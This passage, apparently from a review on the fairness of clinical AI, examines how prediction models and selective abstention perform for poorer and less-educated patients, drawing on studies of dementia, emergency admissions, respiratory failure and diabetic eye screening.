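### Childhood asthma and dementia

The study that most directly compares missing records with errors concerns childhood asthma. Juhn and colleagues (2022) assessed existing models at a single site in the United States, dividing the children by the HOUSES index. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, reports that 41% of the children with lower socioeconomic position had missing records, compared with 24% of the others. The models also made more errors for the poorest quarter, with a balanced error rate 1.35 times that of the other children. This measure gives equal weight to false alarms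 and missed cases:

balanced error rate = (false positive rate + false negative rate) ÷ 2

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50% on this measure. If the rate were 20% for the other children, a ratio of 1.35 would mean 27% for the poorest quarter. The differences in records and errors are consistent with the missing-data explanation, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap in errors would disappear if the records were complete. Because the measure averages the two kinds of error, it also doesn't show whether the poorer children had more missed cases, more false alarms or both.

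Liu and colleagues used the same measure for dementia. They trained four types of model on age, sex and five years of diagnosis codes to predict a dementia diagnosis in the following year. One cohort had 3,041 people, all participants in a research study, and the other had 19,572.

| Model | Smaller cohort: higher HOUSES | Smaller cohort: lowest quarter | Larger cohort: other areas | Larger cohort: most deprived areas |
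|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 29.4% | 31.8% | 25.8% | 27.7% |
| Logistic regression | 35.8% | 39.7% | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| Support vector machine | 45.6% | 47.2% | 31.6% | 34.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 39.3% | 46.2% | 35.5% | 37.5% |

Every model in the table did worse for the poorer group. With the state deprivation ranking, the only exception for men and women combined was naive Bayes, which did better for poorer residents of the larger cohort. Most gaps are a few percentage points. Liu and colleagues report them as statistically significant, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. For the random forest in the smaller cohort, the ranges are 25% to 34% for the higher group and 24% to 39% for the lowest quarter. The pattern also differed by sex. In the same comparison, poorer men had a higher error rate than other men (38% and 27%), while poorer women had a lower rate than other women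 (28% and 33%).

The two cohorts defined dementia differently. In the larger cohort, a person counted as having dementia only if a doctor had entered the code. In the smaller one, participants had detailed cognitive assessments and a committee made the diagnosis. The gap appears in both, so missed diagnoses in the outcome data can't fully explain it. But the inputs in both cohorts were ordinary diagnosis codes, which depend on visits.

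Liu and colleagues expect undiagnosed dementia to inflate the apparent false negatives for poorer people in the larger cohort. But undiagnosed dementia could also hide real false negatives, as in the cleaner's case, because a model's answer of "no dementia" for an undiagnosed person matches the records and is scored as correct. The direction of the overall bias is therefore uncertain.

The team attributes the gaps mainly to having too few poorer people in the training data. To test a remedy, they added synthetic patients until the groups were the same size. This narrowed the gap for all four models when measured by the same index used for balancing. For naive Bayes in the smaller cohort, the relative gap by HOUSES fell from 17.6% to 3.8%. Small samples therefore probably contribute to the problem, although the team did not test whether the reductions were statistically significant. But balancing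 by HOUSES roughly tripled the random forest's gap when measured by the national deprivation ranking. The two indices classify different people as disadvantaged, and only 12% of those in the lowest HOUSES quarter lived in the most deprived areas.

Juhn is also a co-author of the dementia study, so the findings on asthma and dementia are not fully independent. Both also rely on housing or address data to estimate socioeconomic position.

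### Intensive care, emergency admissions and missed visits

Results from other studies are less consistent. Yang and colleagues used a model to predict unplanned readmissions within 30 days among 42,665 adult intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The model gave more false alarms for patients from areas with low household incomes, more adults who had not finished high school, or more workers who commuted by public transport. They suggest that barriers to care may explain this, but they did not test the idea.

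The researchers matched patients to counties to protect privacy, but one county can contain both rich and poor neighbourhoods. The errors they compared were false alarms, so the result doesn't show whether poorer patients' illnesses went unnoticed. The model's probabilities were also a poor basis for abstention because they differed from the observed rates by 39 percentage points on average, and the model wrongly flagged 35% of the patients who were not readmitted.

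In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) checked SPARRA across 4.3 million people in Scotland. SPARRA estimates each person's risk of an emergency admission in the next year, and general practitioners use it to plan preventive care. The score was generally well calibrated in every group, including the most and least deprived fifths of the population. Poorer people's risk was therefore not badly underestimated on average, which counts against the idea that thin records always make them look healthy. One possible reason is that the score uses area deprivation as an input, which could offset some of what the records lack.

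Errors at a fixed cutoff still differed by deprivation. Among people who scored above the cutoff, those in the least deprived fifth were less likely to be admitted. The Boston false alarm rate is a different measure, the share of patients without a readmission whom the model flagged, so the two results do not contradict each other. Among people who scored below the cutoff, the rate of emergencies also varied with deprivation.

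A score can be calibrated in two groups and still produce different error rates. Suppose a practice treats everyone with a predicted risk below 10% as low risk. If most of these patients score 2% in one area and 8% in another, then about 2% of those in the first area and 8% of those in the second will have an emergency. The low-risk label will therefore be wrong about four times as often in the second area.

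Thoma and colleagues also looked at why people with scores below 10% had emergencies or died. In the most deprived fifth, external causes such as accidents, self-harm and assault were markedly over-represented. Even a complete medical record would not predict most accidents, so some confident errors about poorer patients are not caused by missing data.

Education has received less attention than deprivation. In *Predicting missed health care visits during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Reuter, Smolić and colleagues (2023) used survey data from more than 55,500 people in 28 countries, nearly all aged 50 or over, to predict who would miss essential care. The predictors were age, sex, education, employment, and past diagnoses and medicines. Their models reached an area under the curve (AUC) of only about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person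 who missed care above a randomly chosen person who did not.

In 2020, the models performed worse for people with less education, especially women with only primary schooling. On the 2021 survey, the same models performed better for those women than in 2020, but worse for men with lower secondary education and men with degrees. A gap that changes this much in a year is weak evidence of a lasting disadvantage. The models also relied on diagnoses that people reported from memory, not on clinic records.

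### Models that worked as well or better for poorer patients

Wei, Guardo and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic and Survey Data Improves Performance of Machine Learning Model*, found the opposite pattern for long COVID. Their model combined medical records with genetic data, survey answers and readings from devices such as fitness trackers. Its AUC was 0.947 for people earning up to $50,000 a year and 0.841 for those earning more. It was also higher for people who had not completed a year of college (0.908) than for those who had (0.840). People reported their own income and education, which is a better measure than an address-based index.

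Wei and colleagues suggest that recruitment may be the reason. Their participants came from All of Us, a US research programme that deliberately enrols more people from groups that medical research has neglected. If so, the result supports the view that small training samples are part of the problem elsewhere.

The test group of 944 people included fewer than 20 cases of long COVID, too few to settle the matter once they were divided by income and education. Averaging the results over 100 rounds of training and testing does not solve this, because the rounds reused the same few cases. The test group also left out many people with large gaps in their data, because it required genetic data, a medical record, and survey or device data. The study identified long COVID by a diagnosis code that doctors seldom use. If lower-income people receive the code only when they are very ill, their recorded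 cases would be easier to identify, and the model would seem to work better for them than it does.

*Optimising test intervals for individuals with type 2 diabetes* (Pedersen, Damslund and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger counter-evidence, using Danish national registers covering 57,872 people and 405,616 blood sugar tests. The study's model chose whether a patient's next test should be in 3, 6, 9 or 12 months. It chose too long an interval in 22.9% of cases, which was the dangerous error because a patient's blood sugar could then stay high without anyone noticing.

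To check fairness, Pedersen and colleagues divided one group's rate of this error by another's for the 9-month and 12-month intervals, and treated any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25 as acceptable. Every income and education group was within that range. For the 12-month interval, the lowest and highest earners both had a lower risk of the error than middle earners. The range is fairly generous, since it allows one group's rate to be 25% higher than another's, but the results show no consistent disadvantage for poorer or less-educated patients.

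The patients in this study had unusually complete records. Pedersen and colleagues included only people under 70 who had a blood sugar test at least every year or so, in a country where seeing a doctor is free. They give regular testing and free care as likely reasons for the result. This fits the idea that complete records matter more than income, although the study did not compare patients who attended regularly with those who did not. The result may not hold for diabetics who go two years without a test.

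### What happens to confidence

All the results by income or education so far concern errors or rankings. Whether a model abstains depends on its confidence, which researchers have studied in other groups.

Lechuga López and colleagues tested selective prediction on intensive-care patients, using models to detect 25 conditions. Their main model, which combined the medical record with a chest X-ray, had an average AUC of 0.739 when it made a prediction for every case. Averaged over a range of abstention thresholds, its AUC was 0.705, so withholding the least confident predictions made the model slightly worse at ranking the remaining patients. Results varied widely between conditions, and abstention helped for some.

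This happened because the model's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely among patients who had a given condition. The difference averaged 49 percentage points among these patients and 9 points among those without the condition, but it was only 2 points over all patients. The conditions with the largest errors among sick patients also tended to gain least from abstention, and this held for three model designs.

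The measure behind the 49 points combines faulty probabilities with lack of information. Even a perfectly calibrated model would do badly on this measure if a disease were rare and the record contained little evidence of it. In the cleaner's example, a model with correct training data would give "no dementia" a confidence of 0.90 and be right 90% of the time, yet it would be 90 points off for everyone with dementia. Whichever the cause, the model assigns high confidence to the wrong answer for a sick patient.

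When the researchers gave rare conditions more weight in training, calibration among sick patients improved, but the benefits of abstention remained inconsistent. They compared conditions rather than patient groups, using data from one hospital database. Applying the result to income requires assuming that poorer patients' illnesses are less fully recorded.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers, to study missing data in intensive-care records from different hospitals. The set contained the true answer for 90% of patients overall, as intended. In one group with little missing data, it did so for only 82%, so the sparsest records did not produce the least reliable answers here.

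This may be because intensive-care staff order more tests for patients who are sicker or harder to diagnose, so a full record may be a sign of a difficult case. In a community clinic, a full record more likely means that the patient attends regularly. The effect of missing data on confidence may therefore differ between settings, and a hospital cannot assume that its model performs worst for patients with gaps in their records. You et al. reduced the differences by calibrating separately for patients with more and less missing data.

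Another way to measure confidence is to train several models and see whether they agree. Black and colleagues did this for warfarin, a blood thinner, with data on 4,819 patients. Each model recommended a low, medium or high dose, and the models differed only in small random choices during training. Their combined system, a selective ensemble, abstains unless the most common answer leads by more than chance would explain. If ten models split their votes between two doses, at least nine must agree for the system to recommend one.

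The system abstained on 5.0% of patients with ten models and 3.1% with twenty. These rates are for all patients together, and the inputs included race but not income or education. With ten models, about 30% of the answers it gave were wrong even though nearly all the models agreed on them. When the same kind of ensemble answered every case, 31% of its answers were wrong.

Black and colleagues designed the method to make predictions consistent, not to catch every error. Agreement between models is a limited safeguard because models trained on the same data lack the same information. If nobody recorded a patient's illness, ten models trained on those records can all be wrong about the patient for the same reason, and training more won't reveal the illness.

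### Direct evidence on income and education

None of these studies, nor the French speech study described earlier, reports how often a model abstained on patients with different incomes or levels of education. The claim that lower-income patients face more abstention because of gaps in their records is therefore an inference. Researchers have observed more gaps among poorer patients in Minnesota, and it is reasonable to expect that a model that registers a gap will often be less confident. None of these studies tested that expectation for poorer patients, and the intensive-care results on missing data show that it can be wrong.

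The evidence for confident errors is also indirect. Several models made more errors for poorer patients, but the studies did not report how confident the models were in those errors. The Scottish and Danish results suggest that the problem is not universal.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Models like those in the dementia study can produce a probability for each person, so researchers could count how many people in each income group fall below a given threshold. Finding the confident errors is harder, because researchers must also know which people are ill among those who haven't seen a doctor. The smaller Minnesota cohort nearly meets this requirement, since its participants were chosen at random from county residents and assessed for dementia as part of the research. In a similar study with more lower-income participants, researchers could count the people whom a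 model confidently classed as healthy but examiners found to be ill.

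## What clinicians do when the model abstains

Most evaluations of selective prediction estimate the accuracy of the fallback without watching anybody respond to an abstention. Researchers collect decisions that people made without AI, collect the model's predictions for the same cases, and calculate a combined error rate:

total error = coverage × selective error + (1 − coverage) × human error on the deferred cases

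In the earlier X-ray example, the radiologist misread 10% of the deferred films. If that error rate comes from the radiologist's ordinary work, the calculation assumes that clinicians who know a model has abstained make the same decisions they would make without a model.

### Clinicians treating respiratory failure

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. It used written cases based on 45 real patients admitted to a university hospital with acute respiratory failure. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. For each patient, the clinicians rated the likelihood of each condition and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics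 or steroids, the standard treatments for these conditions. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the right diagnoses.

Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored each condition from 0 to 100. The team randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to a selective prediction group, which saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before continuing, clinicians in the selective group had to confirm that this message was not an opinion about the patient either way.

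Across the 45 patients the model made 135 predictions. The selective version withheld 28 of them, nearly all wrong. The main results cover only those 28:

| | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatments not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatments given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

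Seeing the wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and omit more needed ones. Hiding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra omissions. Clinicians omitted 31% of needed treatments when working alone and 42% when the model abstained. That increase was statistically significant, although the uncertainty ranges are wide (22% to 42% and 31% to 53%). Accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues note that in respiratory failure, omitting a treatment may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary one.

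The results for diagnosis are weaker. Diagnostic accuracy, the study's preregistered main outcome, was 63% without AI and 62% with selective prediction. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which was not statistically significant, while false alarms fell from 28% to 21%. Clinicians seem to have been more inclined to answer "no" after an abstention, in both diagnosis and treatment. The study provides stronger evidence that abstention changes which errors clinicians make than that it lowers their overall accuracy.

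Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Despite the check, some clinicians may have read an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent. Seeing scores for the other conditions may also have made those conditions come to mind more easily. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the model gives heart failure a score of 85 but abstains on pneumonia. Heart failure would explain the patient's breathlessness, so the clinician may prescribe diuretics but not antibiotics.

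Previous experience with AI may matter. The false negative rate was 13 percentage points higher with selective prediction than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, and 2 points higher among the 78 who had. The team did not test this difference statistically because the study was too small to compare subgroups. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so something other than experience could explain the difference.

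An online survey also lacks the pressure of a ward and the chance to order another test or ask a colleague. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste could account for part of the change. The abstention rule was unrealistically good because the team used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right, compared with 70% of the answers withheld by the threshold in the X-ray example. A real threshold would therefore hide more of the predictions that help clinicians and let some confident errors through.

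### An animal-spotting task in which deferral helped

An earlier experiment found that telling people a model had deferred made them more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's prediction was right for half of them. The images came with no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

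Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the deferral note alone. Bondi and colleagues think the note led people to expect a hard image and concentrate more, but they did not record how long people took. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. Compared with no message, a correct prediction without the deferral note raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7.

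The two studies differ in what people could still see after an abstention. The wildlife model made only one prediction per image, so people learned from the deferral note only that the image was difficult. The clinicians could still see scores for the other conditions, which could have drawn their attention away from the missing one. They rated cases as slightly harder when the model abstained but still omitted more treatments, so recognising that a case was hard was not enough to prevent these omissions.

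Jabbour and colleagues also explain the difference by the number of outputs. This is plausible, but neither study varied the number of outputs while holding everything else constant. The participants and stakes also differed, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result will hold for other tasks or for experts. If the explanation is right, a tool that checks only for sepsis should cause less trouble when it abstains than one that reports a dozen findings on a chest X-ray. Both experiments tested complete abstention, whereas other researchers have tested how people use conformal sets, which leave a shortlist of answers.

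Both studies also show that a person's usual error rate underestimates their errors on deferred cases. Participants in the wildlife study correctly classified about 66% of the images that the model got right, but only about 51% of those it got wrong, which is close to guessing. Working without AI, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time where the model was mostly right and 62% where it was mostly wrong. Cases that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too, so a hospital should measure its clinicians' accuracy on the cases its model defers.

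### When the deferred cases are mostly alike

The mix of deferred cases can also affect the person who receives them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods, including a simple confidence threshold, on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When set to defer about 10% of all X-rays, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class. If the rarer class is a disease, this sends many of the patients who have it to a human reader, which may be what a hospital wants.

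In the next experiment, 226 members of the public classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. For some participants the two types were equally common, while for others one type made up 90% of the images. People were less accurate on whichever type was more common. They classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced set, but only 62% when 90% of the images were smooth.

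Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the unbalanced sets, participants who switched answers were more likely to be wrong after a longer run. They had no feedback and did not know what mix to expect, whereas a radiologist usually has some idea of how common a disease is. Earlier research on mammography and airport screening found the opposite problem: readers missed targets because they were rare. A deferral rule that changes the mix of cases could therefore change a reader's error rate in a clinic, but the direction of the effect is uncertain.

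The galaxy study compared types of image, so applying its findings to patients with different incomes is an inference. The effect of unequal deferral rates is more certain because it is arithmetic. If a model defers one group's cases more often, people decide more of them, so that group gets more human attention and more human errors.

In the earlier invented example, the model deferred 15% of higher-income patients and 40% of lower-income patients. A radiologist who misreads 10% of the deferred films in both groups will make 15 errors per 1,000 higher-income patients and 40 per 1,000 lower-income patients. Suppose abstention also causes clinicians to omit 11 more of every 100 needed treatments in deferred cases, as in the respiratory study. Over all patients, that adds about 1.7 omissions per 100 needed treatments in the higher-income group and 4.4 in the lower-income group. Even a deferral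 rule trained for fairness could fail to account for these extra omissions if its training data include only decisions people made without AI.

### Who takes over in poorer areas

The argument that abstention harms poorer patients through the fallback has three premises:

- Models defer poorer patients more often.
- The clinicians who take over these patients' cases are scarcer, busier or less used to AI.
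- Such clinicians make more mistakes on deferred cases.

The claim that models defer more often on poorer patients is itself an inference, drawn mostly from gaps in those patients' records. The study by Jabbour and colleagues can't confirm any part of the argument for poorer patients, because it did not measure patients' income and about 90% of its clinicians worked in university hospitals. There is direct evidence that staffing differs between areas, although this varies by service.

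*Medical School Ranking and Neighborhood Characteristics of Initial Practice Location Among Physicians* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2025) examined where newly licensed US clinicians began to practise. Compared with primary care doctors, radiologists had 31% lower odds of working in the most deprived fifth of areas in 2015 and 55% lower odds in 2020. The odds for doctors in medical specialties were 33% and 38% lower. Emergency doctors had higher odds than primary care doctors in both years. When a model abstains, a patient in a poor area may therefore find it easier to see a doctor in the emergency department than to see a specialist by referral. The shortage may matter less for X-rays, since a radiologist in another city can read them.

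For respiratory failure, the fallback may also require an intensive care unit (ICU) bed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Kanter and Groeneveld found that about half of US hospital areas with median household incomes under $35,000 had no ICU beds, compared with 3% of areas with median incomes over $90,000 (summarized in Penn LDI's *Does Access to an ICU Bed Depend on Income?*).

Differences between hospitals are smaller. *Association of Hospital Quality and Neighborhood Deprivation With Mortality After Inpatient Surgery* compared US hospitals by their official star ratings. One-star hospitals had 1.9 nurses per bed and five-star hospitals had 2.5, and patients at the one-star hospitals came from more deprived neighbourhoods on average. But the study found that patients were not clearly sorted into hospitals by neighbourhood, and 9.1% of those from the most deprived areas went to five-star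 hospitals. A patient's neighbourhood is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the hospital that takes over when the model abstains.

When a model abstains in England, a general practitioner (GP) would often have to make the decision instead. According to the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2025*, practices with the most deprived patients have fewer GPs per patient. In 2023/24 these practices received £155.90 per patient, compared with £169.12 for practices with the least deprived patients, even after the health service adjusted patient numbers for need. In Scotland, *Has the new Scottish GP contract improved GPs’ working lives* found that job pressure rose between 2018 and 2023 for GPs in deprived areas, while working life improved for those in affluent areas.

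Abstention could add to this pressure because patients with similar incomes often use the same clinics. At the deferral rates in the invented example, a clinic with only lower-income patients would have to review 400 of every 1,000 films, compared with 150 at a clinic with only higher-income patients. Bondi and colleagues suggest that deferral notes help because people concentrate more, which an overworked doctor may not be able to do.

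Evidence on whether poorer patients wait longer for care is mixed. In Ontario, *Emergency Department Visits, Hospital Admissions, and Wait Times* linked lower income to longer waits to see a urologist. *Waiting Time Prioritisation for Public and Private Providers*, a study of hip replacements, generally found no difference by income deprivation before the pandemic, but in 2020/21 patients in the most deprived fifth waited over 20 days longer than those in the least deprived fifth. Poorer patients may therefore wait longer for care after a model abstains, at least when a service is under strain.

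Clinicians in poorer areas may also have less experience with AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI, after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. If clinicians who are new to AI really do omit more treatments after an abstention, the effect could be larger in these hospitals when they start using such models. This is a reason to study the question more than a prediction, because the difference between hospitals is modest and the difference between clinician subgroups is untested.

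Clinicians with less medical training do not appear to do worse when the model abstains. *Socioeconomic Characteristics of Communities With Primary Care Practices With Nurse Practitioners* found that practices with nurse practitioners outnumber those without them in most of the United States, both overall and in low-income communities. In the respiratory study, the false negative rate was 10 points higher with selective prediction than without AI for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 11 points higher for physicians. After an abstention, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had a treatment accuracy of 61%, compared with 54% for physicians.

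The premise that overworked clinicians make more mistakes on deferred cases has the least support. The staffing studies counted doctors, beds, money and days of waiting, but did not measure how accurately clinicians decided deferred cases.

### When human review is the better service

More deferral may arguably be good for poorer patients, because a person examines their cases while other patients have to rely on a machine. Many patients would prefer the human review. *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* reports that all but one of its focus group participants wanted AI to be only a tool in the hands of an experienced physician. Most would still choose a radiology practice that used AI, so they wanted a physician assisted by AI, and a deferred patient may get only the physician.

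The respiratory study also partly supports the reply. Treatment accuracy was 55% when the model withheld a set of predictions, most of which were wrong, and 50% when clinicians saw them. If a model is wrong more often about poorer patients, hiding its worst predictions could spare them some unnecessary treatment.

Whether deferral reduces a group's errors depends on how the human's error rate compares with the model's on the same cases. In the invented X-ray example, suppose the model would have been wrong about 30% of the deferred films in both income groups. The table shows total error for different fallbacks, leaving aside delay and travel:

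| Who decides the deferred films | Higher income | Lower income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, wrong on 30% in both groups | 8% | 18% | 10 points |
| Clinicians, wrong on 10% in both groups | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Clinicians, wrong on 10% for higher-income and 25% for lower-income patients | 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| Clinicians, wrong on 10% for higher-income and 40% for lower-income patients | 5% | 22% | 17 points |

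If lower- and higher-income patients have equally good clinicians, abstention halves the error gap between them. Lower-income patients gain more because the model defers their cases more often. If their clinicians are wrong on 25% of the deferred films, lower-income patients still have fewer errors than if the model had answered every case, although the gap is slightly wider. If their clinicians are wrong on more than 30%, lower-income patients would have fewer errors if the model never abstained.

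## The cost to patients of being deferred: diabetic eye screening

How much a deferral burdens a patient depends on where the clinic sends the case after the model abstains. English and American diabetic eye screening services, for example, can use similar software on similar photographs but handle unreadable ones very differently.

High blood glucose can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms at first but can lead to blindness, so people with diabetes need regular checks. Several AI systems screen for it using photographs of the retina. They usually abstain because the image is poor, not because confidence falls below a threshold. For example, a cataract may cloud the view, or the pupil may be too small.

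*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in clinical use, reports that between 3% and 24% of images were unreadable. In one study, the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%, so the ophthalmologist could read more than half of the images the AI rejected.

### Where an unreadable photograph goes

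In England, eye screening is free for everyone with diabetes aged 12 and over, according to the government guidance *Diabetic eye screening*. Staff widen the pupils with drops and take two photographs of each eye, and up to three trained graders examine them later. In the proposed AI design, software would read the photographs first and send them to a human grader only if it found signs of disease or could not read an image.

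By then the patient has gone home, so most of the burden of an abstention falls on the service. The patient needs a further examination only if the grader finds serious disease or can't read the photographs either. This design is still a proposal. In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee said it did not recommend automated grading in the programme and was consulting on the evidence (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

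In the American design, staff photograph the eyes during an ordinary primary care appointment and the software gives a result immediately. Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large US health system, referred patients to an eye specialist after either a positive or a "non-diagnostic" result (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*). An unreadable photograph can therefore require a second appointment in another building.

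That appointment is harder for some patients to keep. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* is the protocol for a trial in publicly funded US clinics that serve many low-income patients. Fewer than a third of these clinics offer eye care on site, and their patients often lack insurance, money or transport.

Google encountered the same problem in Thailand, where its software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs in a 2020 field study of nurses using it in clinics. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes later results from a national programme in Thailand with 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where a system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95.4% of the other patients.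 The review still lists image quality and the supply of specialists as constraints.

Developers have also adapted their software to cheaper cameras, which produce poorer images. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* tested one such version on 626 people in US primary care and found no bias by race, ethnicity or sex, but its summary does not mention income.

### Eight systems and 202,886 screening visits

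*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the English design. The team invited 25 manufacturers, and eight accepted. Each system processed about 1.2 million images from 202,886 visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022. The manufacturers could not see the human grades. The team compared each result with the final human grade for the patient's worse eye, which was available for 201,438 visits.

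The programme serves one of the most deprived parts of the country. People from the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods made 37% of the visits, and those from the least deprived fifth made 20%. South Asian patients made 39% of the visits, White patients 32% and Black patients 17%.

A "positive" result in this study could mean that the system detected signs of retinopathy, could not read the photographs or had a technical failure. This matches the proposed workflow, in which a human grader would take over in all three cases, but it means the published positive rates do not show how often each system abstained. The team asked manufacturers to report unreadable images and technical failures as a separate outcome (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025, *Supplementary appendix*), so it may be possible to calculate abstention rates by deprivation from the same data.

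All eight systems detected serious disease well, flagging 96.7% to 99.8% of moderate-to-severe cases and 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative cases, the most advanced stage. For both stages, detection rates in the most and least deprived fifths differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in any system. Most systems did slightly worse for the most deprived patients on moderate-to-severe disease and slightly better for them on proliferative disease.

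Results were less even for mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina, which made up about three-quarters of the cases that needed referral. Detection ranged from 79.5% to 98.3% across systems and varied by up to 16 percentage points between age groups within a system. The largest difference between the most and least deprived fifths was 4.6 points, with higher detection in the most deprived. Few of the missed cases needed urgent referral. Each system missed between 5 and 24 such cases among 18,887 visits by people with referable disease and good eyesight.

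The systems differed far more on patients without retinopathy, flagging between 4.3% and 61.4% of them. Within a single system, the rate varied by 0.5 to 44 percentage points between groups. The smallest differences were between men and women, and the largest was between age groups in the Artelus system, which flagged 19% of retinopathy-free patients aged 30 to 44 and 63% of those aged 75 or over.

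No ethnic group did worst with every product. Artelus flagged 50% of White patients without retinopathy and 33% of Black patients, while EyeNuk flagged 23% and 36%. The results by deprivation were also mixed:

| System | No retinopathy, flagged: most deprived fifth | No retinopathy, flagged: least deprived fifth | Unreadable to humans, flagged: most deprived fifth | Unreadable to humans, flagged: least deprived fifth |
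|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelus | 34.9% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% |
| EyeNuk | 27.7% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 48.5% | 56.2% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| MONA | 4.7% | 3.8% | 39.8% | 29.4% |
| NEC | 60.1% | 63.7% | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| Evolucare | 13.4% | 13.2% | 58.0% | 53.5% |
| Remidio | 9.1% | 8.1% | 55.3% | 43.3% |
| Retmarker | 14.9% | 25.1% | 48.0% | 68.3% |

Four systems flagged healthy patients from the least deprived areas more often, by 4 to 13 percentage points. The other four flagged healthy patients from the most deprived areas more often, but by less than 3 points. Ethnicity may explain part of the difference, since White patients made 45% of the visits from the least deprived fifth of areas and 26% of those from the most deprived fifth. But this would account for only about 3.5 of the 13 points for Artelus, and differences in age may explain some of the rest.

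How these false positives affect patients depends on the workflow. If the Artelus system screened 1,000 healthy people from the most deprived areas, it would flag 349 of them. Under the English design, graders would have 349 more sets of photographs to check, and most of the patients would never know they had been flagged. If a US clinic used the same system, with the same error rate, and referred every positive result, all 349 would be sent to specialist appointments and would face travel fares and lost pay.

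### Why the study needed 200,000 visits

Proliferative disease is rare, so a small study would have contained too few cases to compare groups. Rudnicka and colleagues wanted their estimates to be about equally precise for White, Black and South Asian patients, so they decided in advance that the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals should differ by no more than 1 percentage point between these groups. They expected each system to detect at least 90% of proliferative cases and calculated that they needed 200,000 consecutive visits.

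About 1% of visits (1,978) involved proliferative disease, including 677 by White patients and 374 by Black patients. If a system detected 90% of cases in both groups, the lower ends of the confidence intervals would be about 87.7% and 87.0%, and both would meet the standard. With a tenth as many visits, the lower ends would be about 83% and 80%, and the system would appear less reliable for Black patients only because the study included fewer of their visits.

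The team set this standard for ethnicity but not for deprivation. There were 705 proliferative cases in the most deprived fifth and 362 in the least deprived, so a comparison of these two groups is about as precise. A comparison involving the fourth fifth, which had 247 cases, would be less precise.

### Who has unreadable photographs

Human graders could not read the photographs from 2.8% of the London visits. The rate rose with age, from 0.6% among people aged 30 to 44 to 6.8% among those aged 75 or over. It was 3.4% for Black patients, 3.2% for White patients and 2.3% for South Asian patients. It was lower in the most deprived fifth (2.7%) than in the least deprived (3.2%), although these figures are not adjusted for age.

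*UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found the opposite in a large group of British research volunteers. Participants with an unreadable photograph or scan in at least one eye were older, more deprived and more often from non-White backgrounds than those whose images were all readable. They also had more of every kind of illness the study considered. Cataracts and other illnesses could explain why unreadable images are linked to deprivation in one population but not in another with a different mix of ages.

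These rates show how often human graders could not read the photographs. The last two columns of the table show that the software sometimes gave an answer on the same photographs. Under the English design, a patient with such photographs would get the all-clear without a human check if the software did not flag the patient, even though a trained grader could not have seen enough of the retina to rule out disease.

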